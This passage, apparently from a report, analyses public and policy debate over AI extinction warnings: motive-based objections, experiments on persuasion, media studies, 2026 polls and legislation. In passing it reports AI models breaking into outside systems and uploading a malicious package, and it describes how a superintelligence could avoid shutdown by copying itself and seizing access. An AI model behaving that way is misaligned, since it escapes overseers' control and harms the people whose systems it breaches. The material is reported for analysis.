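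Swoboda and colleagues examine two other popular objections that do engage with the argument. According to one, the "argument from human frailty", AI is dangerous only in combination with familiar human failings, such as carelessness, malice or weak regulation. On this view, people already have good reasons to correct those failings, so they needn't spend much on studying machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several groups of researchers could each behave sensibly and still together create something dangerous. A defender of the objection might call that careless too. But if every harm from technology counts as human frailty, the objection amounts only to advice to avoid mistakes, and people may have to study takeovers to learn which mistakes matter.

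The "checkpoints" argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker responds to the idea of an all-powerful doomsday computer with "don't build one". Other writers point out that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive, because it would depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy ran without them. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether humans wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI tried to exterminate them.

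Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would expect this and could copy itself to other machines, make money by trading and break into systems it had not been given access to. They see more hope in stopping development before anyone builds one. That would require developers to recognize the danger in time and agree to stop, and none of the leading laboratories joined the pause proposed in 2023. Their answer to Schmidt relies heavily on defining superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. It is less convincing for a system only somewhat better than people, which developers would presumably build first. But this dispute is about the fifth premise, and tests of what AI systems can do are relevant to it.

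A third objection they discuss is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Any evidence for this concerns the effects of the warnings and doesn't show that they are false, since a true warning can also distract people.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his most influential argument about motive from an old idea in economics. During American Prohibition in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited by selling alcohol illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and freely available models.

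He thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that big companies want "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers". His example is the American banking reform of 2010, which was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". Those banks are now much larger. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the banks may have grown despite the law. Still, the worry is reasonable, since a licence that took ten lawyers to obtain could put a company with five employees out of business while hardly affecting Google.

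The worry about capture is a reason to doubt the proposed rules, but it doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Alcohol damaged people's livers regardless of who profited from banning it, and an AI system could be dangerous even if AI companies wrote the law against it. Andreessen partly concedes this when he writes that the bootleggers exploit the Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" without considering their arguments. Someone who accepts his account of capture should look for rules that restrain the largest developers without shutting out small ones.

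In October 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay about his fears of AI when David Sacks criticized the company. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that would burden smaller start-ups with paperwork. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, a Californian bill that became law that September. But the law sets safety reporting requirements for large AI companies, not small ones. Anthropic was also the only major AI laboratory to endorse it, which suggests that the others didn't expect it to benefit them. Anthropic might still have hoped to gain on its large rivals, perhaps because it already did much of what the law required, so the episode doesn't prove that its motives were pure.

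### The charge that doom sells

Other critics think the warnings are advertising. Newport calls the practice "doom trolling", and Moneywise's *What's 'doom trolling'* quotes him on companies that "solemnly describe the harms that their models will cause" but act as if they could do nothing to prevent them. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport compares Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds its own successors to the Ford Motor Company announcing in the same tone that its trucks might burst into flames.

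The comparison is a good criticism of Anthropic's behaviour but a poor reason to disbelieve the report. If Ford said its trucks might catch fire, drivers would want a recall; they wouldn't assume Ford was trying to make the trucks sound exciting. Newport's view of the motive had also changed by September. After talking to people connected with the companies, he thought much of the companies' recklessness came from real commitment to futurist ideas, a motive he finds no more reassuring.

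Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most careful version of the charge in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. AI companies have to justify enormous investment, and a machine that could end civilization, he writes, "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf." On the left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) presents the warnings as a way for AI insiders to say that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks stories of rogue AI attract the press and impress investors while the companies do environmental damage.

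In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses the term "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that makes a technology seem powerful. He complains that Coxon never explained how AI would kill everyone and that journalists repeated Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate without asking for evidence. Both complaints are fair, and neither depends on anyone's motives. But he goes too far when he says there is no evidence of AI improving itself, because coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies.

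Bristow and colleagues list several ways companies benefit from talk of existential risk. It makes their products sound powerful, helps them recruit, encourages investment, and gives their executives influence over regulation. News organizations gain readers from it too. Academics and campaigners can therefore help the companies without meaning to. This is plausible, but the fact that someone benefits from a warning doesn't show that the warning was given for that reason.

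Direct evidence that the warnings raise money is scarce, and Marcus gave none for his claim that they do. Moneywise quotes a software executive who says he has seen others in the industry openly call their safety posts "investor catnip", which is suggestive but second-hand. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, while warnings of extinction were spreading. Swoboda and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that ChatGPT both attracted the investors and alarmed the people who gave the warnings.

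The theory is also less convincing for customers than for investors. Serazio himself calls AI "deeply unpopular", so if the companies talked about extinction to win over the public, it has not worked.

### Testimony and argument

The best defence of arguing from motive is that most people can't check claims about AI. They have never trained a model, can't inspect unreleased ones, and don't have time to read the research. They have to decide whom to believe, so it is sensible to ask what a speaker stands to gain. For the same reason, medical journals make authors declare who pays them. A speaker's conduct can be evidence too. When someone says a machine might kill everyone but is helping to build it, outsiders may reasonably wonder whether the warning is sincere, although the speaker may believe that a less careful rival would build it anyway.

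A small calculation shows how much difference a motive should make. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A scientist with nothing to gain then warns about it. The reader thinks she would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't, so it is nine times likelier if the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

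Now suppose the warning comes from an executive whose company profits from it. He would give it with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't. The new probability is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%.

The executive has told the reader almost nothing, so the probability hasn't fallen below 10%. His motive is a reason to ignore his warning, but not to think the danger less likely than before he spoke. People who say "it's just marketing" often lower their estimate of the danger without noticing.

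Usually the reader won't know which kind of speaker is giving the warning. If they think the speaker is equally likely to resemble the scientist or the executive, the chance of a false warning is halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, or 0.45. The probability then rises to about 18%. A half-convincing accusation of bad motives should therefore lead the reader to discount a warning substantially, but not entirely.

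The calculation applies to testimony, where the listener has only the speaker's word, but not to premises that people can check. When one of Anthropic's models uploaded its malicious package to PyPI, people outside the company could know about it, because PyPI removed the package and other organizations' systems had installed it. The incident would still have happened even if Anthropic had announced it purely to impress investors. By contrast, when Anthropic reports how often the same model did serious harm in a simulation that Anthropic built, outsiders largely have to take the company's word until someone else repeats the test.

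Motive also matters when a speaker chooses which facts to mention. Someone can give only true premises and still mislead people by leaving out an inconvenient one. Looking for what is missing takes more work than calling the speaker a doomer or a shill, but it is the right response.

### Interests on every side

The suspicion that warnings are self-serving fits some speakers much better than others. Swoboda and colleagues point out that signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction included academics, politicians and philanthropists who don't share the executives' possible self-interest. Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this would affect the company. Academics can have other motives, such as grants and attention, but company profits don't explain their warnings.

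The suspicion that AI companies exaggerate risks out of self-interest doesn't explain all of their behaviour. Executives in dangerous industries have usually played risks down, as tobacco and energy companies did. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting officials to safety risks. If the complaint was accurate, OpenAI did not want all of its products' risks disclosed. Frightening politicians is also a risky way to avoid regulation, because it may prompt them to regulate.

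People who dismiss the danger have interests too. TIME notes that Andreessen's fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023. By his own standard he looks like a bootlegger on the other side, who would make more money if governments left AI alone. His financial interest doesn't refute his essay, just as earning a salary doesn't refute an AI safety researcher's arguments.

Doubt can be a political tool as well as an honest opinion. From the 1950s, tobacco companies answered the evidence on cancer by insisting that the science was unsettled. They wanted to delay regulation, so they only needed to keep the argument going, not win it. Oil companies later did the same with climate change, and ExxonMobil publicly cast doubt on what its own scientists had confirmed. The tactic would suit the debate about superintelligence well, because the uncertainty is real and some of the world's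 richest companies could lose money if governments act. As late as 2018, there was little sign of an organized campaign like this about AI, and most of the scepticism looked like honest disagreement. Sceptics still deserve to be presumed honest unless there is evidence against them in particular.

Schmidt's case is a useful test of whether people apply the same rule to both sides. When he asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't just turn the computers off, he chaired a company with a great deal to lose from regulation. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through misuse. A campaigner could attribute the earlier opinion to his job, and an accelerationist could find some motive for the later one. Neither explanation would answer his 2016 question, which Swoboda and colleagues tried to answer.

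### What experiments show about personal attacks

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested which criticisms of a scientist make people doubt a scientific claim. They gave 439 American college students, and then 199 adults from across the United States, claims that were invented or unfamiliar. One was that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims stood alone, while others came with a sentence that criticized the study, the scientist or both. For example, participants might read that the scientist had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. Participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale.

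The table shows how much each sentence changed the average rating, compared with the same claim on its own. A negative number means people found the claim less convincing.

| What the extra sentence said | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier study | −0.79 | −0.93 |
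| The scientist had a financial interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues had expected a flaw in the study to do more damage than a financial interest, but the two did about equal damage. The differences between the top four rows were not statistically significant, and the attacks on competence had no significant effect. If this carries over to AI, saying that people are paid to give their warnings should persuade more people than calling them hysterical.

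The participants' reaction may have been reasonable, because they had only a stranger's word to judge the claims by. They also never heard the scientist reply. People who have read an argument about AI, or already have a firm opinion, may react differently.

A label is vaguer than an accusation of taking money, and experiments on the label "conspiracy theory" suggest that it does less to discredit a claim. The experiments bear on the AI debate because Andreessen described the fear of AI as "a conspiracy theory about math and code". Wood, in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, expected the label to make ideas less believable. He asked 150 people to rate the likelihood of various secret plots from 1 to 5, calling them "conspiracy theories" for some participants and "ideas" for the rest. Both groups averaged 2.46. In a larger experiment, 802 people read an invented news story about a Canadian political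 scandal, with either "conspiracy theories" or "corruption allegations" in the headline. They rated the credibility of the accusations on a seven-point scale, and the averages were 4.81 and 4.89 respectively, a difference small enough to be chance.

The British Psychological Society's *Labelling something a "conspiracy theory" does little to stop people from believing* describes later experiments that also found the label made no difference to belief. The psychologist Karen Douglas and her team proposed that people call an idea a conspiracy theory because they already find it hard to believe (PsyPost, 2022). People may likewise use "doomer" for those whose warnings they have already rejected.

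Stronger wording may matter more. When other researchers asked 1,000 American adults about the Kennedy assassination, mentioning the phrase "conspiracy theory" in quotation marks made no difference to their answers. But agreement that Lee Harvey Oswald had help fell from 6.25 to 4.78 out of 10 when the question described this as an "unjustified belief" and "just another conspiracy theory". That version added an explicit judgement and also reversed what participants were agreeing with, so the drop can't be attributed to the phrase alone.

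These experiments measured what people believed in private, but a label might also affect what they are willing to say. Wood cites earlier research on online comments, in which very few people were willing to call their own views a "conspiracy theory", even among those who thought the American government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ridicule could similarly silence people without changing their minds.

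No published experiment appears to have tested the label "doomer" itself, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show all participants the same numbered premises, attribute them to "an AI researcher" for half the participants and "an AI doomer" for the rest, and ask how likely each premise is to be true. They should also ask whether participants would repeat the argument to colleagues under their own names.

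## What the framings do to public opinion

Most people learn about advanced AI risk from the news or social media rather than from safety cases or books about superintelligence, so the effect of each framing depends partly on how often reporters use it.

### What people read

For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The articles came from the six months before and the six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers used software to label every sentence about AI with "semantic frames", which are standard types of situation, such as someone giving a warning. This sense of "frame" is narrower than Entman's.

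The sites published about 132 articles per month before the launch and 842 per month after it. The share with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of that rise may be because the later articles mentioned AI more often, which gave the software more chances to find danger in each one. But danger-related frames also grew as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%, and warnings became three times as common.

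Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from sentences about fraud and other specific abuses, but vague mentions of threats from AI also roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues call the later coverage "much more alarmist". That seems fair for the vague threats but not for the fraud, which had become easier to commit. The 2023 statement on extinction can't explain the change, because the sample ends the day after it was published.

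Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied which AI harms reporters described. They used the AI model GPT-4o to find and classify harms in English-language articles that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that described any harm, 50.6% covered societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal risks such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.24% covered existential risks, and 1.86% covered environmental damage.

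When Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 1,060 harms that people had classified, it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. Small differences could therefore be noise, including the finding that right-leaning outlets covered existential risk slightly more than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). But errors on that scale are unlikely to hide a heavy press focus on extinction. The sample ends almost two years before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, and coverage in September 2026 probably looked very different.

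Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, combined a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. They found three recurring debates about whether engineers design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from large-scale training, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on familiar frames. Hazard analysis has this problem in the third debate because an engineer who wants a better barrier may have no opinion about speed. The interviews covered only AI professionals, and the wider public may divide the subject differently.

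### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lennard argues that warnings of extinction give the industry "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with the harms that AI already causes. She finds the timing of the executives' warnings in September 2026 suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were starting to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms. The journal *Nature* made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how people assess risk in public debate, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

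Even a sincere warning about extinction could crowd out a story about a biased hiring system, because newspapers have limited space, lawmakers have limited time, and people can worry about only so much. But Swoboda and colleagues point out that the argument that such warnings distract from present harms has several steps. Someone who says that extinction talk creates hype, for example, has to show that the hype exists, that the talk caused it, and that it draws attention away from those harms.

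Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI make readers care less about present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and published their hypotheses beforehand. Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

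Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks the results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. If the distraction claim is true, the figures for immediate harms should be negative.

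| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
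| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in four moving up by a point. If anything, they also made people slightly more worried about immediate harms. The exception was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just missed significance after the correction. The third experiment found no such drop, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

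These experiments have limits that matter for the distraction claim. People read five headlines once and answered straight away, which is not much like living through years of coverage. More importantly, ratings don't make people choose between risks. Someone can give both extinction and biased hiring nine out of ten, but an editor can't lead the front page with both. The first two experiments also asked people to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings.

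Some readers have taken the result too far. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Emma Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, rightly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds and leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. A critic such as Lennard could therefore be right about institutions even if every number in the table is correct.

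### What warnings do to readers

Reading about AI in a single sitting can change some opinions. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", affects readers' views. They gave 718 Americans texts about AI with or without such language, and it made little or no difference to almost anything they measured.

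To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other large-scale harms. One passage said that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards these readers thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, a ratio called the Bayes factor. For faith in safety testing, the Bayes factor was about 37.

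But the result on losing control of AI was inconclusive, and opinions on whether AI would replace human workers barely moved. The articles seem to have made people gloomier about AI without clearly persuading them of the central argument for worry. The result on safety testing is also less certain, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, which may explain some of the change. The question about society was the same both times.

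Argument in person may shift opinion more, at least among newcomers. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin presented counterarguments on stage. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about six points, and 61% didn't change their answer. The median rose more because people chose from wide bands and it happened to cross into the next one.

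Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to engage with the counterarguments, which is possible, but two people are weak evidence. The study also had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker was one of the people who measured the talk's effect.

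Tone also matters. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about existential risk from AI raised people's sense of the danger the most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message did more to increase support for regulation, partly because it also convinced people that regulation could work. This lends some weight to the complaint that Coxon frightened people without telling them what to do.

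In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

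Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either. It made people choose between messages, so the one in last place could still have some effect. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. The researchers work for organizations that want public pressure for AI regulation. If anything, this makes the result more convincing, because some campaigners on their side would have preferred extinction to win.

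Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should use everyday worries to build demand for measures against the larger risks. This might work, but people who signed up to protect jobs could reasonably feel misled if the resulting law dealt mostly with runaway superintelligence. They also wrote that three years of extinction warnings had not mobilized the public. Ten months later, Coxon's thread reached a huge audience, which shows that a message about extinction can get attention, but does not yet show that it can get people to act.

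Optimistic messages also shift opinion. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans and found that good news about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. In an older experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves.

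These experiments compare warnings with good news, neutral texts or other warnings. None gives people the same facts framed as alarm, as precaution and as hazard analysis, so nobody can say with much confidence which of the three persuades best. The nearest evidence on precaution is a survey of American adults by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025). *Trust, experience, and innovation* reports that concern about AI was associated with whether people favoured the precautionary principle or unrestricted innovation. That doesn't show that a precautionary argument makes anyone more concerned, because worried people may find precaution more attractive.

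### The polls of autumn 2026

Americans were already wary of AI before September 2026. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly recruited people and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all of them. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the first group was only about twice as large as the second.

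Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, asked about extinction more directly. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This roughly matches the order of concerns in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, and it suggests that public fear of AI is not mainly fear of a robot uprising.

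In the same poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

A Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that month found that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 17% were "almost certain", while 22% saw little or no risk. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Most Americans therefore distrust the leaders of AI companies, but only a minority accept the most popular explanation for their warnings. Perhaps the public thinks the executives are sincere but reckless.

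CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. It and several other polls also covered the pace of development. The polling centre AP-NORC found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026).

| Poll | Published | Answer on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | 16 September | 48% said AI was now advanced enough that development should pause |
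| CBS News | 18 September | Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | 30 September | 30% would stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% would slow down |
| AP-NORC | 8 October | 64% said AI was developing "too fast" |

Polls show that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the share who would stop it varies enough that campaigners for a pause and campaigners for "pacing" could each cite a poll in support. At least part of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Quinnipiac offered four, including slowing down, and fewer than a third of respondents chose to stop. Politico reported 48% support for a pause and a much smaller group who would keep building AI for its benefits.

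### A growing political gap

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry that AI could end humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes another poll, conducted 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious.

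Donald Trump's promotion of AI may have made liberals more suspicious of it and reassured some conservatives. News coverage is a less likely explanation, since right-leaning outlets covered existential risk at least as much as left-leaning ones in the years up to 2024. The gap between the two sides also depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain. Many Trump voters evidently weren't persuaded that the danger was a hoax, although some may have answered before he called it one.

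### What the polls can't show

Small changes in wording can greatly change poll results. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while only 9% said they were mainly excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, without suggesting a middle answer, and 34% said more good. The difference between 9% and 34% could come from the questions alone, without any change in how Americans feel about AI.

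Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Both "could" and "potentially" make it easier to express concern. Roser's reading that 73% "believe there is a risk" is reasonable, but someone can be somewhat concerned about a plane crash while thinking it extremely unlikely. International Business Times' headline *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) went further, turning "somewhat concerned" into fear. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was a fairer headline for the Politico poll than Landymore's "terrified".

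The way pollsters recruit people also matters. Roser left out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, though it selects and weights its samples to resemble the population. The 19-point rise it found among liberals is therefore more reliable than the percentage for either year, as long as it recruited people in much the same way both times.

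Polls also don't show how much people care. It takes no effort to tell a pollster you are "very concerned", and people may say so about a dozen things in a row. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. That may have changed since. Quinnipiac's question on safety standards is better than most because it includes a drawback, slower development, but few people know what they would personally lose if development slowed.

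### Before and after 8 September

Coxon's thread of 8 September was one of the most widely seen warnings about AI ever published, but the balance of opinion hardly moved on the question that best tests its effect. Quinnipiac asked, in the same words before and after the thread, whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%.

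This is weaker evidence than it looks. The March poll questioned 1,397 people, and if the September one was about as large, chance could easily produce a difference of three or four points or hide a real one. The question is also about daily life, so someone who came to believe in September that AI might kill everyone in ten years could still expect it to help with everyday tasks in the meantime.

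The other polls don't show whether the thread changed public opinion. Pew finished its survey in June, and the pollster Ipsos asked a different question in October, whether AI was good or bad for society (17% said "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good"). YouGov reported in September that concerns were "rising quickly", but that alone doesn't show that the thread caused the rise. Anthropic's assessment of Claude's break-ins, Amodei's call for slower development and Trump's "hoax" posts all followed within a week, so anyone who answered a pollster later that month could have been reacting to any of these.

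## What the framings do to law and policy

Public opinion barely moved in September 2026, but politicians reacted within days. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Alarm may have prompted this push, but the timing doesn't prove it, because a politician who decided to act months ago can still quote last week's warning. Finding a framing's words in a document shows only that somebody thought the words would help. To show that the framing changed anything, we need to know what was already under way and what else changed at the same time.

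### Alarm at the summits

In June 2023, about a week after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction risk, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models that year, and that the European Union rushed to extend its AI Act to generative models.

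The timing and wording suggest that the warnings mattered, but they don't prove it. ChatGPT had already brought AI to prime ministers' attention, Sunak had met the heads of the leading laboratories before the statement came out, and he had an obvious interest in giving Britain a leading role.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Within a year, governments had moved from general alarm to securing company commitments on precaution and engineering-style risk management.

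The summit in Paris in February 2025 had "Action" in its title instead of "Safety". The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". Within days, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

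A simple explanation for the change in policy is that Americans had elected a different president, who revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, though people may also have tired of a warning that hadn't come true. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but Britain complained that the declaration had too little on national security and global governance, so its refusal shouldn't be counted as a rejection of AI safety.

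### Washington before and after the September warnings

Much of what Washington did on AI in autumn 2026 began before Jacob Coxon resigned. A June executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In July, after OpenAI's models broke into outside systems, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

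On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. Coxon's thread had appeared two days before the article, so it may have helped the bill but is very unlikely to have started it.

Sponsors give mixed accounts of whether warnings prompted their bills. In Schiff (2026), *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, the Californian senator opens with that week's "news and warnings" but adds that he had been hearing about an existential threat "for years". The Office of Rep. Whitesides draws the clearest link between a warning and a bill, stating that the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to the July statement by AI company employees, by then signed by more than 1,300 people. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their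 successors. A sponsor has a reason to advertise expert support, but the bill's remedy also resembles the employees' request for tools to pace development. The employees made that request in much calmer language than Coxon's.

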